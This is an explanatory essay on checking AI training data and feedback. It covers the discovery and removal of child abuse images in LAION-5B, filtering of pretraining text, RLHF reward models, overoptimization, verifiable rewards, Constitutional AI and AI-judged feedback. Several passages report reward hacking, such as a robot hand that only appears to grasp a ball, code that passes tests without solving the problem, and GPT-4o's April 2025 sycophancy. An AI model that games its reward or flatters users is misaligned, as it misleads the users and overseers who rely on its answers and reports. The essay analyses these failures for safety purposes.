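Once the researchers had some confirmed images, they used the CLIP vectors to find others with similar content, a method called nearest-neighbour search. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives the figures for one part of the dataset, where 27 matches led to 2,773 new candidates. PhotoDNA recognised 88 of the 1,954 candidates that were still online, or one in 22, whereas the study's confirmed images make up only about one in 5.8 million of the whole dataset.

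The team ran the images that matched nothing on PhotoDNA's list through a classifier that Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, had built to recognise new material. They sent the highest-scoring images to Canada for checking. They also compared the exact fingerprints stored in LAION's records with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which required no downloads but could find only exact copies. The researchers viewed none of the material, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

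The study found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, 404 Media reported in *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. LAION took the dataset offline on 19 December, the day before the study came out.

The report calls its own count a "significant undercount" (quoted in the AI Incident Database's copy of the article, 2023). The lists of known material were incomplete, the "unsafe" classifier made mistakes, and about 30% of the links the team tried were dead, though the images may still have been online when developers downloaded them for training. Thiel told Hendrix his gut feeling was that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

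### What a random sample would have found

Suppose LAION had instead asked authorised reviewers to look at 10,000 images picked at random. The chance that the sample contained even one of the 1,008 confirmed images is:

1 − (1 − 1,008 ÷ 5.8 billion)^10,000 ≈ 0.0017

The reviewers would have had about a 0.2% chance of finding any abuse images, and still less than 1% if the true number were five times higher. They would almost certainly have found none, and by the rule of three, that result would have been consistent with as many as 1.7 million abuse images in the dataset.

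A bigger sample could have shown that there was a problem. The reviewers would have needed to look at about 17 million images to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 1,008, which would take about 2,400 hours at two images a second. One person could do that in sixteen months, but would find only about three of the 1,008 and leave the rest in the dataset. The sample of 10,000 was large enough to measure something common, such as nudity, but LAION needed to find particular images.

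### The re-release and the limits of known material

LAION (2024) published a cleaned version that August under the name Re-LAION-5B. It had obtained 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian Centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and more from Thiel. LAION had computed hashes for its own images in early 2023 to protect the dataset against tampering, so it could compare them with the hashes it received without opening any links. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from Thiel's study.

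LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says it refutes claims that the dataset linked to many thousands of such images. But it is an upper bound only for material that LAION's partners already knew about, and the breakdown suggests that their lists had large gaps. The Canadian Centre's hashes matched 1,129 links and the Internet Watch Foundation's matched 18, at most 1,147 in total, so at least 1,089 links, nearly half, matched only the hashes that Thiel supplied. Some of those may be false alarms, since outside organisations had validated fewer than a third of his suspected cases. Still, a developer that relied only on the two charities' lists would have left all 1,089 in. LAION also used cryptographic hashes, which miss resized copies.

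LAION also took a cruder step against unknown material. It removed every image that combined a very high "unsafe" score with suspicious words in the caption. These came to about 65 million images, or 1.1% of the dataset, and roughly 29,000 for every link on the list of matches. Deleting so many also made the abuse images much harder to pick out. Thiel had worried that if LAION deleted only the bad links, anyone could compare the old and new versions and get a directory of abuse images.

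Even a dataset small enough for people to view can go unchecked for years. NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train software to detect nudity. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported nearly 680 known or suspected abuse images in the collection. The Centre looked only for material it already knew, so the true count may be higher. Even at the reported rate of about one in a thousand, a random sample of 10,000 images would probably have contained around ten. One authorised reviewer working at the speed of ImageNet's labellers could have viewed the whole collection in about 100 hours, so its size can't explain why nobody had checked it. It had been available for download since June 2019, and more than 250 academic works had cited it, used it or used a classifier trained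 on it.

Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all told Bloomberg that they now scan their training data automatically (*Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training*, carried by The Star, 2026). Amazon reported hundreds of thousands of items to NCMEC in 2025, while the other companies together made only a handful of reports. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society points out that all 380,000 reports Amazon made in the first half of the year were hash matches to known material.

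Amazon told Bloomberg that it deliberately set a loose threshold for a match, which produced a high share of false positives. That is a reasonable way to clean a training set, where losing some harmless pictures does little harm, but it is much less helpful to the organisation that receives the reports. Amazon had checked its data by machine and left other people to sort the matches. It could not say where the images had come from, and the head of NCMEC's tip line said that her staff could do nothing with the reports.

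Classifiers can look for material that is not on any list. OpenAI announced one on 16 November 2026 in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* and offers it free to organisations it approves. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), these organisations need a way to review what the classifier flags and report it to NCMEC. The classifier's output needs human review more than a hash match does, because a hash match points to an image that an analyst has already judged.

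### Whole datasets for training, samples for ethics

Birhane and colleagues object that companies treat a dataset's size as a virtue when they train a model but as an obstacle when they check the data for racism, abuse or poor quality. They give the example of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-caption pairs but tested for racial bias on only 10,000 images, equal to 0.0025% of the size of the training set.

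The example is weaker than it looks. Those 10,000 pictures came from FairFace, a separate collection of faces, and OpenAI used them to test how the finished model behaved. The size of the training set barely affects how accurate such a test is. Birhane and colleagues also complain, with better reason, that OpenAI kept the 400 million pairs private, so nobody outside the company could check them by any method.

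Their own audit also used samples. They drew 16 million captions at random from two LAION datasets, one of 400 million pairs and one of 2.3 billion, and ran a hate-speech classifier over them. It flagged 0.30% of captions in the smaller dataset and 0.34% in the larger. A sample was enough for their question, and using one was not hypocritical, because they had far less computing power than the companies they criticise. With that many captions, the sampling error is tiny, and the classifier's mistakes matter much more. For example, one caption it scored as aggressive was a joke telling a man to burn his pants. Having people read a few hundred of the flagged captions would have improved the estimate more than scoring another 16 million by machine.

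Birhane and colleagues also warn against extrapolating from samples of the web, because pages link to one another and so are not independent. Their warning is a good reason not to assume that a larger crawl will resemble a smaller one, and their two datasets did differ. But a random sample from a fixed list still represents that list, even if its entries are related.

The objection is strongest for checks that software can do. LAION had already run CLIP on every image, which takes much more computing than comparing an image's hash with a list. Thiel told Hendrix that if LAION had worked with a child-safety organisation from the start, it could have filtered out all the known abuse images while assembling the dataset. LAION said in its reply on Hugging Face that it didn't think it had access to all of NCMEC's hashes, and more reviewers would not have given it that access.

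Which checks can cover everything depends on what the developer wants to know about an item:

| Question | Can software check every item? | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the caption fit the picture? | Yes, as CLIP did for LAION | Choose the cutoff |
| Is it a known abuse image? | Yes, with a list of hashes | Build the list and confirm matches |
| Does it resemble a known abuse image? | Yes, with stored vectors | Confirm the candidates |
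| Is the caption hateful? | Roughly, with a classifier | Recognise jokes, quotations and news |
| Did the person shown agree to its use? | No | Ask, or respond to complaints |

A reviewer with unlimited time would do little better than a machine on the last question, because the answer usually isn't in the picture. Thiel came across many intimate photographs that the people in them had probably never meant to share. LAION learned of other pictures only because a researcher at Human Rights Watch sent it 399 links that might reveal private details about children. LAION could confirm the problem for only some of them, but it removed every one that was in the dataset.

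### Searching and filtering text

Language models learn from far more text than anyone could read. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025) covered 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training data of Apertus, an open family of models from Switzerland. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading that much would take about 240,000 person-years, compared with 450 for LAION-5B. Here the claim that people cannot review every item is plainly true.

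Earlier researchers often examined a sample, such as 1% of Common Crawl or a million random pages. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues instead built a full-text index, which lists the documents that contain each word. A search can then find every occurrence without going through all the text again. It can also find phrases whose words are separated by other words, which the largest earlier index could not easily do. Building and searching the index, including trial runs, took less than 0.1% of the computing power used to train Apertus, so a lack of computing power is a weak reason for developers of such models not to make their data searchable.

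The search results were harder to use. The researchers looked for slurs, obscenities and chemicals named in a book on chemical weapons. One list of offensive terms matched about 1.2 billion English documents, but the most common terms were ordinary words about sex and, in other languages, words like "dying" and "killing". The chemical list matched nearly 3 million English documents, mostly because it included substances such as glycerine and nitric acid. Reading those documents at one minute each would take 27 person-years.

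Rarer terms closely linked to weapons gave more informative results, and many of those matches were in languages other than English, so an English-only search would have missed them. Like a hash list, an index finds only what someone thought to look for, so it won't turn up a document that explains a dangerous procedure in unusual words.

Developers therefore also use classifiers that score every document. For educational text, later developers followed the approach of FineWeb-Edu, which Hugging Face released in 2024. Hugging Face had Meta's Llama 3 rate about 450,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. It then trained a much smaller classifier to predict those ratings and ran it over all of FineWeb, a collection of trillions of tokens drawn from Common Crawl. The Apertus team kept pages that scored 2 or higher.

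In this design, an AI judge replaced people even for the sample. At a minute a page, people could have rated 450,000 pages in about four person-years, so the number of pages didn't rule out human labels. Using a model was cheaper and faster, but the small classifier copied Llama 3's standard for "educational" and applied it to everything. The Apertus team's filters for toxic text had a different gap, since they covered nine languages and let text in less common languages through unfiltered.

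O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used a similar filter to keep a model from learning about biological weapons. Software first checked every document against a list of technical terms. Documents with fewer than two of the terms went straight into the training set, and the rest went to a slower, better classifier that judged the text as a whole. No person judged individual documents, and the filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

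The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered data and tried to teach them the missing knowledge. The models resisted this training even after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and they did no worse at unrelated tasks. But they could use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so the filter offers little protection when a model can search the web.

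Some hazardous documents probably got past both stages. That may be tolerable for this purpose, because the developers can test the finished model to see whether it has learned the subject. But an abuse image does harm just by being in the dataset, so testing the finished model can't make up for missing one.

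## Reward models: training on a small share of human judgments

After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes an attempt, gets a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A program learning to play a video game can use the game's own score as the reward, but a chatbot's answers have no built-in score for helpfulness, so the reward has to come from people or from something that stands in for them.

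Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, called it "prohibitively expensive" to have people supply the reward directly, because reinforcement learning systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. Watching 1,000 hours of play at normal speed would take one person nearly seven months of full-time work. A laboratory could pay for that once, but every new experiment would require it again. The researchers' Atari runs also took only about a day, so keeping up with 1,000 hours of play would take about 42 people watching around the clock.

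They used a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to predict what people would prefer and then scores everything else. Using these scores to train a system is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In these experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the system did.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

While the system practises and adjusts itself to earn more of the predicted reward, a program shows a person pairs of clips from its recent behaviour, each one or two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie or says that the two can't be compared. The reward model adjusts its predictions throughout to fit all the comparisons so far. The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave much more consistent answers when comparing clips than when scoring them one at a time.

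Let R₁ and R₂ be the total reward that the model predicts for each clip. The predicted chance that a person prefers the first is:

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) ÷ (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn comparisons into scores. Chess ratings work in much the same way. The chance that a person prefers the first clip depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal and 88% if the first clip is two points ahead.

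To train the reward model, the researchers minimised a loss, a number that is larger when the predictions are worse:

loss = −(sum over all comparisons of log P(the clip that the person chose))

If the model gave one clip an 88% chance of being chosen, the comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the person chose that clip and 2.13 if they chose the other. Confident mistakes therefore add a lot to the loss, and training reduces it by moving the scores towards what people chose. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that a person had answered at random, since people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

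The researchers trained three reward models on different samples of the comparisons. They then gathered ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as they needed and showed people the pairs on which the three models' predictions differed most, to focus people's time where the reward was most uncertain. On some tasks, however, random pairs gave better results.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks where the true reward was known. On seven Atari games with 5,500 comparisons each, the results were mixed. The method beat ordinary training on one driving game but never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. People took three to five seconds per comparison. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues put the cost at about $36 for labelling, at the US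 minimum wage, and $25 for computing.

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it, although nobody had written a formula for a good backflip. The training took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, so contractors who didn't know the method might have needed more.

### From video clips to chat answers

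Judging text takes much longer. *WebGPT* (2021) describes a model that answered questions using a web browser. Comparing two of its answers took about ten minutes, around 150 times as long as comparing two clips. OpenAI hired 56 contractors for the project, and five of them supplied about half the data.

The next year, OpenAI used RLHF to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the work of about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts for the system to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. In the last stage, the researchers trained the system on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, using the reward model to score its answers. In 85% of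 comparisons, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answer to the original GPT-3's.

A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so 33,000 rankings gave between 198,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. These totals overstate how much people contributed, because pairs from the same ranking are closely related. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass: it fitted its training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

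*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models. Based on the average lengths in the paper, reading each conversation and both answers at 250 words a minute would take about 40 person-years, about as long as the human outlining for Segment Anything.

Labellers often disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A second group, who had produced none of the training data, agreed 77% of the time. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers agreed 72% of the time, and taking the majority view of three raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers agreed with one another on only 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on the difficulty, but on about 95% of those they had discussed.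 Some of the disagreement therefore probably came from haste or misunderstanding rather than taste, although people may also give way to a colleague during discussion.

A reward model learns from these labels and predicts people's choices about as well as another labeller would. InstructGPT's reward model predicted 72% of the choices made by labellers whose work it had trained on, and 70% of those made by other labellers. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model agreed with people 81% of the time when they had called one answer significantly better, but only 55% when the difference was negligible. Meta's separate safety reward model missed 45% of the unsafe answers in Meta's own test set at the cutoff for treating an answer as unsafe.

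It is unclear whether Llama 2's last stage of training produced too many answers for people to judge. The stage ran for 200 to 400 rounds with 512 answers in each, or 102,400 to 204,800 answers in total. People had already made about seven times as many comparisons as the higher total. At a minute per answer, they could have scored every answer in one run in one to two person-years. But the largest model took only about five and a half minutes per round, so about 93 people would have had to work at once to keep up.

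Meta could have paid for that, but only for a few runs. It trained five successive versions in several sizes and compared many variants, mostly using the reward model's scores "to save costs and increase iteration speed". The main advantage of a reward model is that developers can reuse the same human judgments in every later experiment.

### Training against the judge

Scoring is harder for a reward model than for the filters in the previous section, because the system being trained changes in response to the scores, while a photograph stays the same whatever score CLIP gives it. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, training makes that kind more common. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, if longer answers were usually better among the ones people compared, the reward model may learn to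 reward length itself, and the system's answers will keep getting longer after the extra length has stopped helping.

Measuring this with people would take a huge number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead. They called it the gold model and defined its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90% of them. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold scores of its answers.

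They optimised with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n, which leaves the language model unchanged, generates n answers to each prompt and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far each method had moved the results from the starting model. This is the average, across the optimised system's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1) ÷ n, using natural logarithms.

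Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The true reward, counted from zero at the start, then follows these formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. Gao and colleagues fitted the constants separately for each method. For best-of-n, both changed with the size of the proxy, but for reinforcement learning only β did. They chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it held up to n = 60,000.

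As an example, take best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25. These values are made up to keep the sums simple.

| Answers per prompt (n) | Distance from the start (d) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4.0 | 0 |

Choosing the best of 150 answers gives the highest true reward. Choosing from 22,000 is no better than choosing from six, and with 24 million the gain disappears. The proxy's score keeps rising down the table, so a developer who looked only at that score would see steady progress.

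Larger proxies and more comparisons made the decline milder, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier and did not raise the true reward the system could reach at a given distance from that model.

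Methods that train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the true reward.

Because the gold model was right by definition, these experiments leave out the mistakes people make. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The people watching preferred what looked like success, so a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would have rewarded the hand for appearing to grasp the ball.

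### Fresh labels

Collecting more labels before training starts helps, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a much larger gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found, and proved for a simplified version of the problem, that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to:

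√(the smaller of log M and K)

Here M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. If the gain follows this formula exactly, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only 41%, even when K is large. A small share of human judgments therefore provides much of the available benefit, and a developer can't fix a poor reward model just by buying more labels of the same kind. The formula also gives a rule for when to stop, since K should grow only as fast as log M. A plain logarithm fitted the results for the smallest models about as well, and the researchers have yet to test the formula with human preferences.

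All of those comparisons were between answers from the starting model. Developers can instead pause training periodically, have people compare answers from the current model, and update the reward model before continuing. Christiano and colleagues had earlier tried collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training. Because the early clips taught the reward model only part of how to play Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never tried to score, and the rallies went on and on.

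Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches for the same reason. *Llama 2* explains that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the chat model starts giving new kinds of answers, so the team gathered fresh comparisons using the latest version before each new round of training.

Gao and colleagues estimated that if a developer covers the distance d in k equal steps and trains a new reward model before each one, the formula for reinforcement learning adds β × d × log k to the true reward. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, covering a distance of 6 in one step goes well past the peak and gives a true reward of 0.62, while two steps of 3 give 1.35 each, or 2.70 in total. The researchers did not test the estimate's assumptions that α and β stay the same from one round to the next and that the distances add up.

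A more recent theory deals with the underlying problem, reward shift, where the reward model has learned from one mix of answers and has to score another. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove an upper limit on the resulting error:

average error on the current answers ≤ C × typical error on the training answers

The typical error is the root mean square, and the coverage coefficient C measures how far the two mixes differ. Suppose flattering answers made up 1% of the training data but make up half of what the model now writes, and that the answers are otherwise the same. Then:

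C = √(0.5² ÷ 0.01 + 0.5² ÷ 0.99) ≈ 5

On a scale from 0 to 1, a typical error of 0.1 could then become an average error of up to 0.5. If the developer collects fresh comparisons in which half of the answers are flattering, C falls to 1 and the limit on the average error returns to 0.1. If the training data contained no flattering answers, C would be infinite and the theorem would provide no guarantee. Tang and colleagues do not work out how many labels each round needs.

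Fresh labels correct the reward model only where labellers judge the new answers accurately. If labellers prefer answers that flatter them, a new batch of comparisons will train the reward model to score flattery highly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something like this happened to OpenAI when it released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honest or sensible answers. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

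OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The company trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. For this update, it added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Users tend to favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment separating the effects of the changes.

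Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard automatic tests, and the results looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Expert testers also spent time talking to the model, and some said it felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems.

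OpenAI released the update because users liked it, despite the testers' unease. It later wrote that this was "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training. If users rate flattering answers higher, a more flattering model does better in the test. A larger test would only have measured users' approval more precisely, just as checking more ImageNet labels in the same way would have repeated the same mistake. The testers were far fewer, but they learned things from a few careful conversations that the ratings did not show, because they were judging whether the model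 behaved as OpenAI intended rather than whether users liked its answers.

This is only one case, and OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. A company that held back every model that felt slightly off to someone might never release anything. But the testers' remarks were a good reason to look more closely. With the users' permission, people could have read a few hundred conversations from the A/B test and judged whether the model in each one was telling the user what they wanted to hear. At five minutes each, 300 conversations would take only 25 hours.

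OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was a matter of judgment and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said it would rely less on short-term feedback and more on users' long-term satisfaction.

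### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, developers don't need a model of human preferences, because a program can check every answer. They call this a verifiable reward. Leike pointed out in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) that in chess, a developer can let the system make any legal move and look at who won, without understanding its strategy. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a known solution. For code, it can run tests on what the model wrote.

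People still have to write or at least approve the rules, solutions or tests, but only once per problem instead of once per attempt. With 10,000 problems and 1,000 attempts at each, a program can score ten million answers without anyone reading them. Unlike a learned reward model, which can become less accurate when the model starts to write unfamiliar kinds of answers, the program doesn't become less accurate just because the answers are unfamiliar. For example, the correct answer to a sum is the same however unusual the working is.

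But in training, the system can still learn to exploit anything the check leaves out. A program that compares only final answers gives full marks to a faulty argument that happens to reach the right number. Code can pass its tests by returning the expected outputs for the tested inputs without solving the general problem. A proof checker such as Lean is much harder to fool because it verifies every step, although someone still has to make sure the formal statement means what they intended.

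A verifiable reward can therefore replace human labels only to the extent that a program can check what people want. For board games and formal proofs, the program can check nearly everything. For mathematics problems with a single answer, it can check the result but not the quality of the explanation. For code, it can check only what the tests cover, which often leaves out security and ease of maintenance. Leike gave the example of a whole codebase written by a model, which people can't reliably evaluate because it may contain many subtle bugs. He expected RLHF to start failing on such tasks and proposed using AI critics to help people find the bugs.

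Many requests to chatbots have no single correct answer to check against. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted the requests that OpenAI's customers were sending in 2022, about 57% were for brainstorming or open-ended writing. Only about 18% were for classification or answers to questions, the types that are easiest to check automatically. A program can check whether a cover letter is under 300 words, but not whether it is good, or whether a reply to someone in distress is honest or merely pleasing. For tasks like these, the reward has to come from people, from a model of their preferences, or from an AI model that compares the answers in their place.

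## Constitutional AI: written principles in place of human labels

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution, to guide an AI model in comparing answers. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how they used it to train a chatbot to avoid harmful answers without asking people to label which answers were harmful.

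### Critique, revision and comparison

The researchers started with a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it would go along with almost any request. They gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of these, and a language model had written the rest. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app that can do it.

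The researchers then told the model to criticise its own answer and rewrite it, following a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. In the rewritten answer, the model called the hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The model criticised and rewrote its answer four times for each prompt, with a new random principle each time. The researchers trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

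The first rewrite usually removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and large models did about as well without them. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow, although the frequent errors weaken that reason somewhat.

In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. Another language model was given both answers and a principle from a second list of 16, and used the principle to choose between the answers. One principle was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer, so the data reflected how close each choice was. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, and the rest of the process was ordinary RLHF.

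People still supplied the labels for helpfulness, in 135,296 comparisons, and the reward model learned from both these and the AI-generated labels for harm. Crowdworkers also made more than 18,000 comparisons to test the finished models. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the new model less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm.

That test somewhat favoured the new method, because the older model had learned a standard that Anthropic no longer wanted. Anthropic had asked its earlier workers simply to choose the less harmful answer, and they had often rewarded evasive refusals. It told the testers to prefer answers that explained the model's objection.

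### Why Anthropic replaced the labels

There were few enough harm comparisons for people to make them all. At a minute each, the 182,831 comparisons would have taken about 1.7 person-years, and people had already made nearly as many for helpfulness.

Bai and colleagues wanted to see how far AI could supervise AI, since models might one day outperform the people checking them. They also wanted a chatbot that explained its refusals, and a way to change its goals without collecting new human labels each time.

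Anyone can read 16 principles in a few minutes, but RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels. The most interesting reason Bai and colleagues give for using principles is that no one can "feasibly understand or summarize" what so many labels add up to.

This is a good but limited argument for writing the standard down, because the model's 182,831 verdicts are just as impractical to read through as human ones. The principles show what Anthropic wanted, but someone still has to look at the verdicts to find out how the model applied "ethical" or "polite."

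### AI and human feedback compared

Anthropic had changed several things at once, so its results couldn't show whether AI labels were as good as human ones. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested this at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* by keeping the pairs of answers the same and changing only who labelled them. They trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2, then Google's main language model. They used each reward model to train a small chatbot and had people judge the results.

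| Task and measure | Before this training | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: how often people preferred them to the starting model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: how often people preferred it to the starting model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of answers that people called harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The small differences on the first two tasks were not statistically significant. When people compared the two trained systems directly, they chose the one trained with AI feedback 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67 at 2023 prices, excluding the cost of training human labellers.

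PaLM 2 agreed with the human labels on 78% of summary pairs, while people agreed with one another 73% to 77% of the time. But the researchers tested the model only on pairs where the human labeller was confident, which were presumably easier.

An AI judge is also fast enough to score every answer during training, which people could not do in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues. Lee and colleagues tried this with a small judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10. People preferred summaries from the system trained this way 60% of the time over those from a system trained with a reward model, which had learned from the same judge's labels. One likely reason is that a reward model becomes outdated as the system changes, whereas the judge rates each new answer directly.

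### What a fixed budget buys

Comparing equal numbers of labels is unfair if one kind costs far more, so in *Human or Synthetic?* Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) gave each kind of data the same budget. They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on helpful dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts, using either existing human datasets or conversations that one AI model had written and another had judged.

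They estimated that a human example cost $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid crowdworkers. A synthetic example cost about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summaries, and nearly all of that went to running the judge, which voted 32 times on each pair. A budget of $1,000 bought 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic ones for helpfulness.

Most of the benefit from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars spent on it. After that, the models stopped improving, and some got worse. Spending up to $1,000 on human data did little for helpfulness, and synthetic data did at least as well at every budget where the researchers tried both.

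Human data beat synthetic data only with a much larger budget. At $13,000, or 10,000 examples, the best human dataset beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models. Human data never matched synthetic data on summaries. Splitting the $13,000 between human and synthetic data generally gave worse results than spending it all on the better of the two.

The source of the human data also mattered a great deal. The best dataset came from annotators who compared chatbot answers under written guidelines. Training on preferences inferred from Reddit votes made all three models worse. Reddit users may vote for a comment because it is funny.

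An AI judge decided which trained model gave better answers, so it may have favoured models that had learned from another AI judge. Banerjee and colleagues had two members of their team judge 50 comparisons per task and compared the results with the AI judge's. For helpfulness, the AI judge agreed with one person 72% of the time and with the other 76%, while the two people agreed with each other 80% of the time. The model that wrote the synthetic conversations was also small, and a better one might have allowed the trained models to improve further.

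These results strongly support using synthetic data for a student with $400. They give a large company much less reason to do without human data, because it can easily afford $13,000 and human data was still improving the models at that level of spending.

### Rubrics: experts write the criteria once

A general principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" is little help in grading medical advice, so developers ask experts to write a rubric, a list of criteria for one question. An AI judge then checks each answer against the rubric.

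HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 realistic health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) puts the number of physicians at 262. One criterion gives an answer seven points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections. Another deducts eight for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one.

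With a rubric, the experts' work grows with the number of questions but not with the number of answers a model gives. A typical HealthBench question has about 12 criteria. If a model answers it 1,000 times during training, the AI judge makes 12,000 judgments and the physicians do no extra work. Unlike people in RLHF, who look at answers without having to state their standard, rubric writers state their standard and may never see the answers.

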